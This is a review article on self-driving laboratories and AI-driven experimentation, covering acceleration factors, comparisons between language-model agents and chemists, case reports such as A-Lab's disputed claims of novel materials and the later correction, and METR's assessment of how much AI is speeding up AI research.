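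The gains from running experiments in parallel and from choosing them well don't always multiply. If each test takes an hour, a robot that fills a 96-well plate could run all 69 random experiments at once and finish in an hour. A program that waits for each result before choosing the next test would need 12 hours, but it would use only about a sixth of the material. Choosing well is therefore worth most when materials are expensive or the equipment can run only one test at a time.

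### What the published factors add up to

Adesiji and colleagues found 111 studies of self-driving laboratories, of which about 40 per cent measured performance against a reference. Their review covers 42 studies with 63 comparisons. It lists 33 acceleration factors, ranging from 1.3 to 100 with a median of 6. These are grouped below by where the results came from.

| Source of the results | Number of factors | Median | Range |
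|---|---|---|---|
| New physical experiments | 7 | 18 | 2.5 to 56 |
| Replays of old data | 19 | 5 | 1.3 to 100 |
| Computer models | 7 | 7.4 | 1.3 to 25 |

In a replay, the program picks a recipe from a list that a laboratory has already tested and looks up the result. Replays need no new experiments, so researchers can repeat them many times to average out luck, and they know in advance which recipe on the list is best. But the program can't try recipes outside the list. The highest factor, 100, comes from a simulated search for metal films, in which 100 chosen experiments did as well as 10,000 random ones. The simulation used a model built from experimental data, rather than measurements of 10,000 real films.

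New physical experiments are the best evidence because they include the noise and faults of a real laboratory. The median of 18 is high, but it comes from a mixed group of seven factors. Two come from the plastic structures described above. Another comes from a comparison of two versions of Bayesian optimisation. A fourth is probably in the wrong category, since the review describes it elsewhere as based on an existing dataset.

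A fifth acceleration factor, 37.5, comes from a search for light-emitting particles called quantum dots. The researchers first ran 150 experiments spread evenly over the possible recipes, and the best result was a light-emission efficiency of 151 per cent. (These particles can emit more than one photon for each one they absorb.) The program then reached 158 per cent in four more rounds, and 150 divided by 4 is 37.5. However, the program had learned from the first 150 experiments. If those count towards its total, it needed 154 experiments to beat the best result from the first 150, and the acceleration factor is about 1.

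The remaining two factors are 2.5, for the stability of a solar-cell film, and 10, for gold nanoparticles. Other physical comparisons measured the quality of the results instead of the speed. In one, within 85 sets of conditions, Bayesian optimisation found four times as many good solar-cell films as an evenly spread search. In another, it found a catalyst 2.3 times as active as the best from random search. It seems safe to conclude that Bayesian optimisation beats random or evenly spread testing on real equipment, but the size of the advantage is uncertain.

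Adesiji and colleagues also report that acceleration tends to increase with the number of variables, or dimensions, in the search. There is good theoretical reason to expect this. Suppose a recipe works only if the amount of each ingredient falls within a particular fifth of its range. For an even chance of success, random search needs about 3 tests with one ingredient but 433 with four, because only one recipe in 625 then works. A program that learns from each test can avoid much of that increase.

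The data only partly support the trend. The median factor rises from 2.5 for searches with up to three variables to 10 for those with four, but falls to 7.4 for those with five or more. The searches also differ in their materials, targets and references, and any of these differences could hide an effect of the number of variables or make one appear where there is none.

The enhancement factor usually peaks at 10 to 20 experiments per variable, so in a search with four ingredients, the program's lead over random search would be largest after 40 to 80 experiments. Random search then gradually catches up, because the program has little left to find. The size of the peak varies widely, partly because researchers use the same name for two measures. The peak is between 1 and 2 when the factor compares the best result found, but has been as high as 23 when it compares the number of good recipes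 found.

Simulations by Adesiji and colleagues suggest that the method helps most on problems with narrow peaks, where only a few recipes are good. In 100 searches on each of several artificial problems, the program took longer to find narrow peaks but had a larger advantage there. Noisy measurements slowed the search, especially on the hardest problems.

### Comparisons with people

Chemists don't choose experiments at random, so a person is a more useful baseline than random selection. Only two of the 33 acceleration factors involve a person, and both are 1.3. In the first, people and a program looked for the best temperature for making a material, using a computer model with one variable. The people needed 13 or 14 tries, and the program needed 10 with suitable settings. The second replays data on battery electrolytes and compares a person with random search, not with Bayesian optimisation.

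A larger comparison tested a program that used Bayesian optimisation against 50 expert chemists. Each chemist tried to find the conditions that gave the highest yield in a reaction, and the program attempted the same task 50 times. Each attempt allowed up to 100 experiments, chosen from a set whose results a laboratory had already collected. The chemists' yields were 15 per cent higher over the first five experiments, but by the fifteenth the program was ahead on average. It reliably found conditions with a yield above 99 per cent, and within 50 experiments it found the best conditions, which none of the chemists did.

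The chemists presumably led at first because they knew which conditions usually work, while the program had to learn everything from the results. A laboratory that can run only ten experiments might therefore do better to ask a chemist. With 50 chemists and 50 runs, luck is unlikely to explain the program's later lead. The main reservation is that the task had a fixed list of options and nothing could go wrong in the lab.

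In a July 2026 test on real equipment, a team of chemists did better than a language model. Yeow, Xiao and colleagues, in *Large language models do not replace chemists in a closed-loop catalysis experiment*, used a robotic laboratory at the University of Liverpool to look for mixtures, drawn from 25 possible ingredients, that produce hydrogen from water under light. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 chose the first 23 batches of 16 experiments. From there, the chemists and the model each chose 160 more experiments.

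The chemists' best mixture was more active on average than the best from either of two runs by the model. They also tested more distinct mixtures, 88 against 75 and 64 in the model's runs. They first tried replacing the organic catalyst in the best mixture so far with each of three related ones, and their eventual best mixture contained one of the three. To check whether the model had just been unlucky, Yeow and colleagues restarted it 20 times from the same point, and its search was still narrow. Of the 320 mixtures it proposed, 194 had the same four ingredients as the existing best mixture, and only 2 had the four ingredients in the chemists' best mixture.

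The model saved human time, taking about an hour to decide what to test, while the chemists spent 34.7 person-hours. But people had to check its work, because it made reasoning errors that nobody would have noticed otherwise. Researchers also had to tell it that the hydrogen detector had been reaching its limit, so the best early mixtures may have been better than they looked. Only one human team took part, and another might have done better or worse.

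### Language-model agents against Bayesian optimisation

A standard Bayesian program contains only the chemical knowledge that its users build in. An agent based on a language model can draw on published research and write code to analyse the results, but it may not use those results well.

An early study suggested that agents built on language models did not learn from experimental results. Gupta, Hartford and Liu, in *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains*, tested agents built on openly available models with tasks in genetics and molecular design. The agents performed just as well when the results were shuffled so that they no longer matched the experiments, so the agents must have been relying on what they had learned in training. Standard statistical methods consistently beat them.

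Later results are more favourable. In *Can we automate scientific reasoning in closed-loop experiments using large language models?*, Cissé, Cooper and colleagues (2026) found that language models working alone did best when they chose one experiment at a time. According to the University of Liverpool's summary of the study, *Can We Automate Scientific Reasoning in Closed Loop Experiments*, the models sometimes beat both Bayesian optimisation and combinations of the two approaches.

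*A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories* (Qin, Wu and colleagues, November 2026) compared the two approaches on the same robot. The task was to mix red, yellow and blue food colouring with water to match a target's light absorption at three wavelengths. The robot mixed and measured a sample about every four and a half minutes, and each search ran for 48 samples without human help. The agent used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Its instructions called the liquids and measurements only x and y, so it could not use knowledge of colours.

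| Target | Samples the Bayesian program needed | Of these, chosen after its random start | Samples the agent needed | Acceleration factor of the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 9 | 10 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 34 | 22 | 23 | 1.5 |
| 3 | No match in 48 | 36 | 11 | More than 4 |

The agent did better on all three targets, but the Bayesian program was at a disadvantage because its first 12 samples were random. The agent matched two of the targets within 12 samples. It began with five planned samples, one with equal parts of every liquid and four with a single liquid each. On the first two targets, the Bayesian program needed about as many samples after its random start as the agent needed in total. If it had started with the same five planned samples, it might have closed much of the gap, although it might also have made worse choices with less data.

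The third target is better evidence for the agent. The Bayesian program settled on a narrow range of reddish mixtures, and its closest match had about three times the error of the agent's. On the second target, however, the Bayesian program's best match was closer than the agent's. Each program tried each target only once, and the Bayesian program mostly used standard settings that an expert might have improved. Qin and colleagues write that firmer conclusions may need more experiments. Two of the five authors co-founded the company that makes the robot, but the company has no obvious stake in which program performs better.

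The agent's success shows that a language model can learn from results, since the agent had no other information. It wrote code to fit several kinds of curve to the data and never used Bayesian optimisation, although the software was available. It took 19 seconds on average to choose a sample, compared with 16 for the Bayesian program, and the three searches cost $20.83 in model fees.

An agent can also run a Bayesian program instead of replacing it. In *La Agente Óptima* (Möller, Bai and colleagues, 2026), an agent set up and supervised a Bayesian search for better conditions in a light-driven reaction. The paper compares this search with an earlier one on the same equipment, in which people directed the Bayesian program.

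| | Agent in charge | People in charge |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments | 23 | 50 |
| Best yield | 58.8% | 70.9% |
| Best yield for the same spending on materials | 58.8% | 63.9% |
| Experiments with no yield at all | 2 | 27 |

The agent's search cost 13 per cent less, even though the language model's fees exceeded the cost of the chemicals, and it used 39 per cent as much starting material. The people achieved a higher yield, though, even with the same materials budget. This may be partly because the two searches had different goals. The agent also sought to use less catalyst, reagent and light in its first 20 experiments, and aimed at yield alone only in the last three. Given this trade-off between yield and economy, neither search was clearly better.

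### Reasons to discount the factors

An acceleration factor depends on the search method used for comparison. If a good chemist needs half as many experiments as random search, a program with an acceleration factor of six over random search has a factor of only three over the chemist. Sometimes the comparison is with an estimate rather than a real search. *The convergent laboratory* (2026) describes a project that took 5 weeks to find a record-breaking catalyst for turning carbon dioxide into propylene, compared with an estimated 60 weeks for conventional work. This 12-fold gain came partly from a better choice of experiments, but also from equipment that tested 30 catalysts in two hours and from scientists who corrected the model by hand.

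Comparisons from one laboratory are also hard to apply to another. Abolhasani and Amanda Volk point out in the abstract of a 2024 paper, which NC State reproduces, that every search has its own requirements, even when the number of variables is the same. A factor of 10 for gold nanoparticles is little guide to what a battery laboratory should expect.

In nearly all of these comparisons, people fix the goal and the list of ingredients beforehand, so the factors measure only how quickly a program searches within those limits. In a second test by Möller and colleagues, the agent looked for a mixture of ethanol and detergent whose droplets would meet a surface at an angle within one degree of 65 degrees. The closest it got was 67.8 degrees. It concluded that the two ingredients probably could not reach the target and recommended changing them. If so, running the tests in a better order would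 not have helped. The recommendation may have been the most useful result of the search, but it would not count towards either factor.

The same test showed how a mistake in setting up a search can waste experiments. The agent's program recorded every failed measurement as an angle of 180 degrees, which is a very bad result. When the program proposed a mixture with more ethanol than the equipment could prepare, it recorded 180 degrees, and its next eight proposals were all far from the region with the better mixtures. Later a lamp moved slightly, two measurements in that region failed, and the program recorded them as bad results too. The agent eventually found the error in its records, but a person had to find the problem with the lamp.

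Selective publication probably makes the factors too high. None of the 33 is below 1, although noise should occasionally make the reference look better by chance. About 60 per cent of the studies that Adesiji and colleagues found reported no comparison. Some researchers may have made one and left out a disappointing result, while others may just have avoided the work of a second search. Many of the comparisons also come from researchers who were introducing the program they tested, so they had reason to tune it more carefully than the reference.

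Finally, the counts often leave out the experiments that researchers ran to build the system and choose which ranges to search. Suppose this set-up takes 200 experiments. A program that needs 12 experiments where random search needs 69 saves 57 per search, so the laboratory breaks even on its fourth search. Compared with a chemist who needs 35, the program saves only 23 per search, and the laboratory breaks even on its ninth. A laboratory that runs the same kind of search for years can easily make up for the set-up experiments, but one that moves to a new problem every few months may never do so.

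## Case reports: what robotic laboratories have found

Controlled comparisons measure how quickly a program reaches a target that people have set. They provide little evidence about whether its findings were new, correct or useful. That evidence comes mostly from case reports, in which the builders of a robotic laboratory describe one project and its result.

Most of these projects improved a recipe that already worked. One laboratory tried to make materials that other software had predicted. A few projects looked for explanations, and these came closest to doing what a scientist does.

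### Adam and Eve

According to King, Jan Żytkow and colleagues were the first to let an AI system control laboratory equipment directly, in 1990. King's own robot Adam, whose main results appeared in 2009, investigated which genes are responsible for certain enzymes (proteins that speed up chemical reactions) in yeast. Biologists knew that yeast carries out the reactions that need these enzymes, but they had not identified the genes.

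Adam's program contained a model of yeast chemistry written in logic. It looked for yeast genes that resembled genes for enzymes in other species, and proposed that they coded for the same enzymes in yeast. Each proposal implied that yeast without the gene would grow differently from normal yeast when both received certain nutrients. The program picked the experiments that would best separate competing proposals. Robots then grew the yeast strains in small wells and measured their growth, and the program revised the probability of each proposal.

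Adam tested 20 proposals about 13 enzymes, and its measurements supported 12 that had no earlier evidence. King's team supplied the model and the yeast, and later confirmed some of the conclusions by hand. They also found that other biologists had already published strong evidence for six of the 20, but that evidence was missing from Adam's database. Those six were not discoveries, but they are good evidence that the method works, because the program proposed the right genes without the published answers.

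King's next robot, Eve, screened compounds for drugs against tropical diseases. Eve tested some of the compounds on its list, learned from the results which chemical structures tended to work, and chose the next compounds accordingly, so it did not have to test them all. People chose the diseases and the proteins to target. In 2015 King's team reported that TNP-470, a compound developed against cancer, blocks an enzyme that one species of malaria parasite needs. This was a laboratory test on an enzyme, and the history of drug screening shows that such a result can be far from a treatment.

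Researchers have used a new version of Eve to study yeast again. *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* (Wik, 2026), a news article from Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, describes how the researchers added language models and automated reasoning to the robot. They gave the system the yeast genome, a description of yeast metabolism and the results of earlier studies. It then proposed questions, recommended experiments, evaluated the results and refined its ideas. People still set the priorities and judged what the findings meant.

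The findings are modest. For example, a 2025 preprint of the study reports that the nutrient glutamate made yeast grow even more slowly when the cells were also exposed to a compound called spermine. This is a new fact about yeast rather than a new theory. King is the senior author of both this study and the work on Adam and Eve, so independent confirmation would be worth more than another result from the same group.

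### The Liverpool robot chemist

In 2020 a team led by Andrew Cooper at the University of Liverpool reported on a robot that moved around an ordinary chemistry laboratory. It had an arm on a wheeled base, and it carried samples between instruments and used them much as a person would. Its task was to find a better mixture for making hydrogen from water under light.

The chemists chose the ingredients and the limits on their amounts, which gave the search ten variables. A program using Bayesian optimisation chose batches of mixtures, and the robot weighed out the solids, added the liquids, put the samples under the light and measured the hydrogen produced. The robot ran 688 experiments in eight days. The best mixture was six times as active as the one the search started from.

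The result is easy to believe because the instrument directly measured hydrogen, which was what the chemists wanted. The factor of six is a gain over the starting mixture, so how impressive it is depends on how good that mixture was. It is not an acceleration factor, because this experiment, unlike the later Liverpool experiment by Yeow and colleagues, had no group of chemists working on the same problem.

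### A-Lab's claim

Software can predict new crystalline materials much faster than chemists can make them. The builders of A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, wanted robots to close that gap. In *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) reported that the lab had made 41 of 58 predicted compounds in 17 days.

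The researchers took their targets from the Materials Project, a database of computed materials, and cross-checked them against a similar database from Google DeepMind. They removed compounds that were toxic, very rare or likely to react with air, and those that appeared in a large collection of published recipes. That left 146, from which they picked 58 whose starting powders they could readily get.

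For each target, a program trained on published recipes suggested up to five sets of starting powders, by analogy with known materials. Another program chose the temperature. Robots weighed and mixed the powders, heated them in a furnace for several hours, ground up the product and measured it by X-ray diffraction. Crystals scatter X-rays most strongly at angles that depend on how their atoms are arranged, so the pattern of peaks helps identify the crystal. Neural networks identified the compounds present and their proportions. If the target made up more than half of the sample, the laboratory counted the attempt as a success and stopped. If none of the first recipes worked, a third program used the failures to design new ones.

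People loaded the powders and containers, cleaned sample holders when the clean ones ran out, and analysed patterns by hand when the automatic analysis fitted them badly. After the run, they reground or reheated the products of 11 failures, which produced two more targets.

A-Lab tried 355 recipes, of which 37 per cent produced their target. Recipes based on the literature produced 35 of the 41 targets it made, and the program that learned from failures added the other six. The program also improved the yield for three targets that earlier recipes had produced in part. Most of A-Lab's successes therefore came before it began to learn from its own results. They depended on recipes that chemists had published and on robots that could try them quickly.

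### The criticism

Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, objected to the analysis soon after the article appeared. He, Leslie Schoop of Princeton University and others then went through the results one by one and concluded that A-Lab had discovered no new materials (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, 2024).

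Their main argument is that a "new" material in the Materials Project database may be an ordered version of a disordered one that chemists have known for years. In an ordered crystal containing magnesium and nickel, for example, each metal has its own places in a repeating pattern, while in a disordered crystal the two metals share the same places at random. Disorder is very common in real materials, but it takes a lot of computation to model, and the database contains only ordered structures. To show that the new material exists, a laboratory therefore has to show that the atoms are ordered.

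Mg₃NiO₄, one of the compounds that people finished by hand, is a clear example. The predicted ordered crystal should produce a peak at about 21 degrees, but the measured pattern has none there. The rest of the pattern fits an ordinary blend of magnesium oxide and nickel oxide. The repeating unit of such a blend shrinks steadily as nickel replaces magnesium, from 4.214 ångströms for pure magnesium oxide to 4.172 for pure nickel oxide. A-Lab's sample measured 4.203, about a quarter of the way along, as expected for a blend with one nickel atom for every three magnesium atoms. The sample therefore had the right composition but probably not the predicted structure.

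Some of A-Lab's X-ray scans could not have settled whether a compound was ordered or disordered. For a compound of magnesium, copper and vanadium, the peak that would distinguish the ordered version lies at 9.3 degrees, but the scans began at 10 degrees. Five other targets belong to a family of lead and antimony compounds related to the pigment Naples Yellow. In three of them, the metals that would have to be ordered scatter X-rays so similarly that the two versions are hard to tell apart by diffraction.

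Leeman and colleagues examined 43 compounds, including the two that people had finished by hand. They treated 36 of these as full successes by A-Lab's own standard and found fault with the analysis of 35. Many had more than one problem. In 24 cases they found no evidence for the predicted order, and in 18 the calculated pattern matched the measured one very poorly. In eight, the structure that A-Lab fitted to the data was not the predicted one. Three compounds were already in the literature.

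The critics reconstructed the measurements from published graphs and did not claim that their fits were definitive. Their case does not depend on those fits, because anyone claiming a new material has to rule out the known materials that could produce the same pattern, and A-Lab's software mostly looked for a match with the target. Palgrave told Chemistry World (2024) that the automatic analysis was at a "completely novice human level".

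Susan Latturner, a solid-state chemist at Florida State University who was not involved, told the magazine that the approach was interesting and deserved publication in a leading journal. She thought it would work better for molecules, where changing the composition usually changes the structure in an obvious way. Gerbrand Ceder, one of A-Lab's leaders, replied online that a person could analyse the samples better, but that the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. His reply reasonably defends the experiment, but it does not justify the word "novel" in the paper's title.

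### The correction

Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues published their *Author Correction* in 2026, after reanalysing the diffraction patterns by hand. Reviewers had checked the new analysis, which confirmed 36 of 40 reported successes and left four inconclusive. The forty-first compound no longer counts because the team had mistakenly included it in the training data. The team also wrote that by "novel" they had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science.

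| | Original article (2023) | Critique (2024) | Correction (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets | 58 | 58 | 57 |
| Targets made | 41 | 3 | 36, with 4 inconclusive |
| Share made | 71% | 5% | 63% |
| New to science | 52 targets believed to have no earlier report | None of those made | No longer claimed |

The corrected version replaces "novel materials" in the title with "inorganic materials". Its supplement, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023), lists earlier publications on the targets. For 38 of the 42 compounds that the robots or the staff had reportedly made, it gives an earlier report of the same or a closely related compound. The original version, by contrast, stated that 52 of the 58 targets had no known earlier report.

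The critique and the correction still differ on how many targets A-Lab made, partly because they differ on what counts as making one. A sample can have the right elements in the right proportions and the right overall framework, but still lack the predicted order. The new analysis used the same diffraction patterns, so it could not have proved that the order was there in cases where those patterns cannot distinguish ordered from disordered crystals. The corrected figure of 36 is the best count of A-Lab's identifications that held up under expert review, but it is not a count of new materials, and chemists who care about order may think it too high.

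CaFe₂P₂O₉, a phosphate of calcium and iron, was the only one of the 43 compounds that Leeman and colleagues found convincingly identified. A-Lab's first recipes for it melted at 1,100 °C. At 800 °C they produced two other phosphates, which had little tendency to combine into the target because doing so would release very little energy. The program therefore tried other starting powders, and one set formed a different intermediate that would release almost ten times as much energy when it reacted to form the target. Further heating gave a sample that was 75 per cent target. Leeman and colleagues did not count the compound as new, because mineralogists had by then reported it in nature. The mineralogists' paper came out after Szymanski and colleagues had submitted theirs, so A-Lab may well have made the compound before anyone had described it.

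A-Lab could make and measure about 21 samples a day, but experts took months to establish what some of them were. Making samples had been the slow step, and once robots did that, identifying them became the bottleneck. Leeman and colleagues point out that a robotic laboratory may be no faster than a traditional one if people have to do the analysis.

### A catalyst with eight elements

In a 2025 *Nature* paper, Zhang and co-authors described a robotic platform for finding catalysts. The platform, built at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is "multimodal" because its software combines several kinds of information, including published papers, chemical compositions, microscope images and test results. They used it to search for a catalyst for a fuel cell that runs on formate, a simple salt. These cells usually use palladium, which is expensive.

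The software used the literature to narrow the search and then chose recipes by Bayesian optimisation. Robots mixed the ingredients, made the catalysts by very rapid heating and tested them. Cameras monitored the experiments, and when results were hard to repeat, a model that interprets images generated possible explanations. Researchers set the goal and stayed involved throughout.

In three months the platform explored more than 900 compositions and ran about 3,500 electrochemical tests. The best catalyst contained eight elements and gave 9.3 times as much power per dollar as pure palladium. The team also tried it in a working fuel cell, which is a better test than measuring the catalyst alone. But power per dollar depends on metal prices as well as performance, so a catalyst that performed no better than palladium could still score well if it were made mostly of cheaper metals, and its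 score would change with the price of palladium.

### GPT-5 and a cheaper way to make protein

In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported a much larger search, this time in cell-free protein synthesis, which uses the contents of broken-up bacteria to make protein in a test tube. The mixture contains this bacterial extract, DNA that encodes the protein, and many smaller ingredients such as salts, sugars and amino acids. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, by Smith, Wong and colleagues, describes how the language model GPT-5 looked for a mixture that would make each gram of protein cheaper.

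GPT-5 designed experiments for whole plates of 384 wells, and a separate program rejected designs that the laboratory could not carry out. Robots in Boston dispensed the liquids, incubated the plates and measured the protein. The chosen protein glows, which made it easy to measure. The results went back to GPT-5 for the next round. Only two of its 480 plates had basic design errors. In one of them, a unit conversion error filled the wells with nothing but two sugars.

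OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) reports more than 36,000 mixtures over six rounds, but Smith and colleagues count 29,527 in the six rounds and 36,000 in the whole project. The work took six months. The cost per gram was 40 per cent lower than with the best published recipe, from a 2025 study by Olsen and colleagues, and the yield was 27 per cent higher.

The cost per gram is the cost of a litre of mixture divided by the grams that litre produces, so one can work out roughly where the saving came from.

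| | Olsen and colleagues' recipe | Cheapest new recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Protein per litre | 2.39 g | 3.04 g |
| Extract and DNA, per litre | about $1,530 | about $1,200 |
| Other ingredients, per litre | about $145 | about $80 |
| Total per litre | $1,676 | about $1,280 |
| Cost per gram | $698 | $422 |

The higher yield alone would have cut the cost to about $550 a gram. The rest of the saving came from a lower cost per litre, mostly because each litre contained less extract and DNA. The laboratory's protocol, rather than GPT-5, fixed the amounts of both for every mixture, at lower levels than in the older recipe. GPT-5 found combinations of the other ingredients that produced more protein from less extract and DNA.

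Even that is hard to credit to GPT-5 alone. Measurements of identical mixtures initially varied by more than 40 per cent, and Ginkgo's staff reduced the typical variation to 17 per cent by changing the stock solutions. The staff also bought ingredients GPT-5 requested and wrote the instructions that ran the robots. The largest improvement came in the fourth round, after the staff had switched to a different DNA design and improved the extract, and GPT-5 had gained access to the internet, data-analysis tools and the paper by Olsen and colleagues. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* notes that this makes the gains difficult to attribute. The figures for the older recipe also come from published work. A side-by-side test of both recipes with the improved extract would have separated GPT-5's contribution from that of the staff.

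The headline figures come from small tubes that people filled by hand, whereas GPT-5 learned from results in plates. Mixtures in tubes get more oxygen and make far more protein. The cheapest recipe yielded 3.04 grams per litre in tubes and 0.29 in plates, the lowest plate yield of the six recipes that Smith and colleagues list as their best. The recipe with the highest plate yield ranked fifth in tubes. The plates may have been a poor guide to yields in tubes, although six recipes are too few to measure a correlation and the plate results were noisy. Scannell and Bosley suspect that many drug screens have a similar problem.

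It is also unclear how far the result extends to other proteins. Smith and colleagues tried one of the new recipes on 12 other proteins. A standard test clearly detected six of them, and a more sensitive test detected nine.

GPT-5 also proposed some explanations. It observed that mixtures containing spermidine, a cheap compound found in cells, made more protein, and suggested that spermidine stabilises DNA and RNA. In the last round the median yield was 0.253 grams per litre with spermidine and 0.131 without. But GPT-5 chose which mixtures got spermidine and may have added it mostly to recipes that were already good. Smith and colleagues call such explanations plausible and say they need further experiments. Adding spermidine to a random half of the mixtures would have been a simple first test.

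### Where the record is thick and where it is thin

| Aim | Cases | How well the results have held up |
|---|---|---|
| Improve a known recipe | Liverpool robot, Zhang platform, GPT-5 with Ginkgo | Gains measured directly; the share due to the machine is uncertain |
| Make predicted things | A-Lab | 36 of 40 identifications confirmed; claim of novelty withdrawn |
| Find new explanations | Adam, updated Eve | Adam's builders confirmed some findings by hand; both cases concern yeast |

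The original Eve does not fit neatly into the table. It searched a fixed collection of compounds for one that blocked a chosen protein, so it was most similar to the laboratories that improved recipes.

The most plentiful evidence is for improving recipes, and the searches reviewed by Adesiji and colleagues are mostly of this kind too. The work suits a machine because an instrument can measure success, such as the amount of hydrogen or the brightness of a well. These cases are good evidence that robots and software can carry out useful searches with little human labour. They support the modest claim that robots make experiments cheaper. They may also support the stronger claim that robots allow searches nobody would have tried by hand, since few chemists would be willing to mix 36,000 recipes themselves.

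The evidence on predicted materials comes mainly from one laboratory, A-Lab. It may look the worst of the cases because outsiders have examined its work far more closely than that of any other laboratory. None of the others has received a critique like the 29-page one published about A-Lab, and some of them might have needed corrections too.

Robotic laboratories have produced fewer explanations than other kinds of results. Adam and the updated Eve came seventeen years apart, and the same scientist led both projects. An explanation is also harder for a machine to check, because it has to be better than the alternatives, including ones nobody has written down. A-Lab's software failed at a simple version of this task when it did not account for the possibility that a sample was a known material.

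### Averages and the pace of a field

A single case report can prove that something is possible. In 2009, for example, Adam showed that a machine could propose and test a correct idea about a gene. It takes much more evidence to show that robotic laboratories are usually better than ordinary ones.

Suppose 100 robotic laboratories each attempt one project, and only the ten that succeed publish their results. Those ten papers would look the same whether 100 ordinary laboratories with the same budgets would have succeeded five times or 20 times. To compare the success rates, a reader would need to know about the 90 failures and how often the ordinary laboratories would have succeeded.

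Selection also happens within a project. In GPT-5's last round, the robots tested 7,809 mixtures, usually in four wells each. If measurements of identical wells vary by 17 per cent, the average of four varies by about 8.5 per cent. Even if all the mixtures had been equally good, the luckiest would have appeared about a third better than it was, which is more than the reported gain of 27 per cent. Smith and colleagues dealt with this properly by testing the best recipes again in fresh tubes, which makes their report much more trustworthy than one that gives only the best result of a long search.

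A laboratory's output in its best weeks is a poor guide to its usual pace. A-Lab tried 355 recipes in 17 days, or about 21 a day. Over a year and a half, it processed 2,455 samples, or between four and five a day. Planned pauses or other kinds of work may explain some of the difference, but extrapolating from those 17 days to a full year would have overestimated the laboratory's output nearly fivefold.

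The gains from different cases cannot be averaged, because they were measured against different baselines. The Liverpool robot improved on its own starting mixture, the Zhang platform on the cost-effectiveness of palladium, and GPT-5 on a published record. A sixfold gain over a poor starting point may be worth less than a 27 per cent gain over a recipe that experts had spent years refining.

A growing number of case reports would not show that a field was moving faster, because the number could rise just from more laboratories buying robots, even if each laboratory discovered no more than before. Measuring the pace would require counting discoveries of similar value over several years, along with the money and time spent on them.

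Laboratories could make their reports more informative by publishing a list of targets before they start and then accounting for every one. A-Lab's report partly did this by naming all 58 targets and explaining the 17 failures, attributing 11 to slow reactions and three to probable errors in the predictions. The debate over its success rate, both among critics and in the correction, was possible only because of that list. None of the other cases here includes a success rate for comparison.

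## Measurements of the feedback loop in AI and robotics research

Robotic laboratories rarely publish enough data to show whether they are getting faster from year to year. AI companies keep much better records. They run many of the same tests on each new model, and they know how much computing power and staff time went into it. They also use their models in research on the next ones, so someone with access to the records can check whether AI is speeding up its own development.

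### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Anthropic gave such access to METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, between August and October 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate covers well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a way to check the answer.

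According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time people on the project for eleven weeks and interviewed about 15 employees. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's list of the internal data it saw, which includes measures of each main stage of training, the computing power each used, test scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that METR did not have unrestricted access to the company's systems or to the unreleased models themselves.

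Most of the public evidence comes from an index called AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It combines scores from many tests into one scale, so that new and old models can be compared even if they were given different tests. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The figure depends a good deal on choices in the analysis. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable choices gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggests that this last result may differ because Anthropic's earlier figures were understated, or because its models are less tuned to the tests than other companies' models. Mowshowitz notes that an earlier estimate of about 1.7 rose to 1.9 when METR added unreleased models. METR would not be surprised if the true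 figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, AI would account for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, raising the pace to roughly 1.7 times the old rate. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute (the computation used to make a model) does not explain the change. It is much less sure about the 80 per cent, and thinks other factors probably contributed in late 2025, when the acceleration began. Anthropic had credited an earlier jump, in its model Claude Mythos, to human research after interviewing the people involved.

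Outsiders can't check the 80 per cent figure. Anthropic had the right to remove anything not already public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The cuts included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and capabilities research.

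METR received no payment for the work other than free use of Anthropic's models. One team member received a job offer from Anthropic during or before the project and declined it, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also acknowledges that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions. Readers have to take much of the estimate on trust, though none of this is a strong reason to think the estimate is wrong.

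Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for when AI has doubled the speed of progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reads the assessment as showing that the company had already crossed it. Cotra works at METR but was not on the project and did not see the redacted evidence. Anthropic said in an amended securities filing of November 10 that it had met the threshold, but it based this on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the company's models had crossed an early warning threshold by mid-July, though it agrees that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

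### Google DeepMind's steady rate

A month earlier, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which accompanied a new model, had reported no significant speed-up in Google DeepMind's own progress. According to Decrypt's summary, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI was writing most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. Google's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Argon scored above the trend, which Google credited to more computing power and investment by the organisation.

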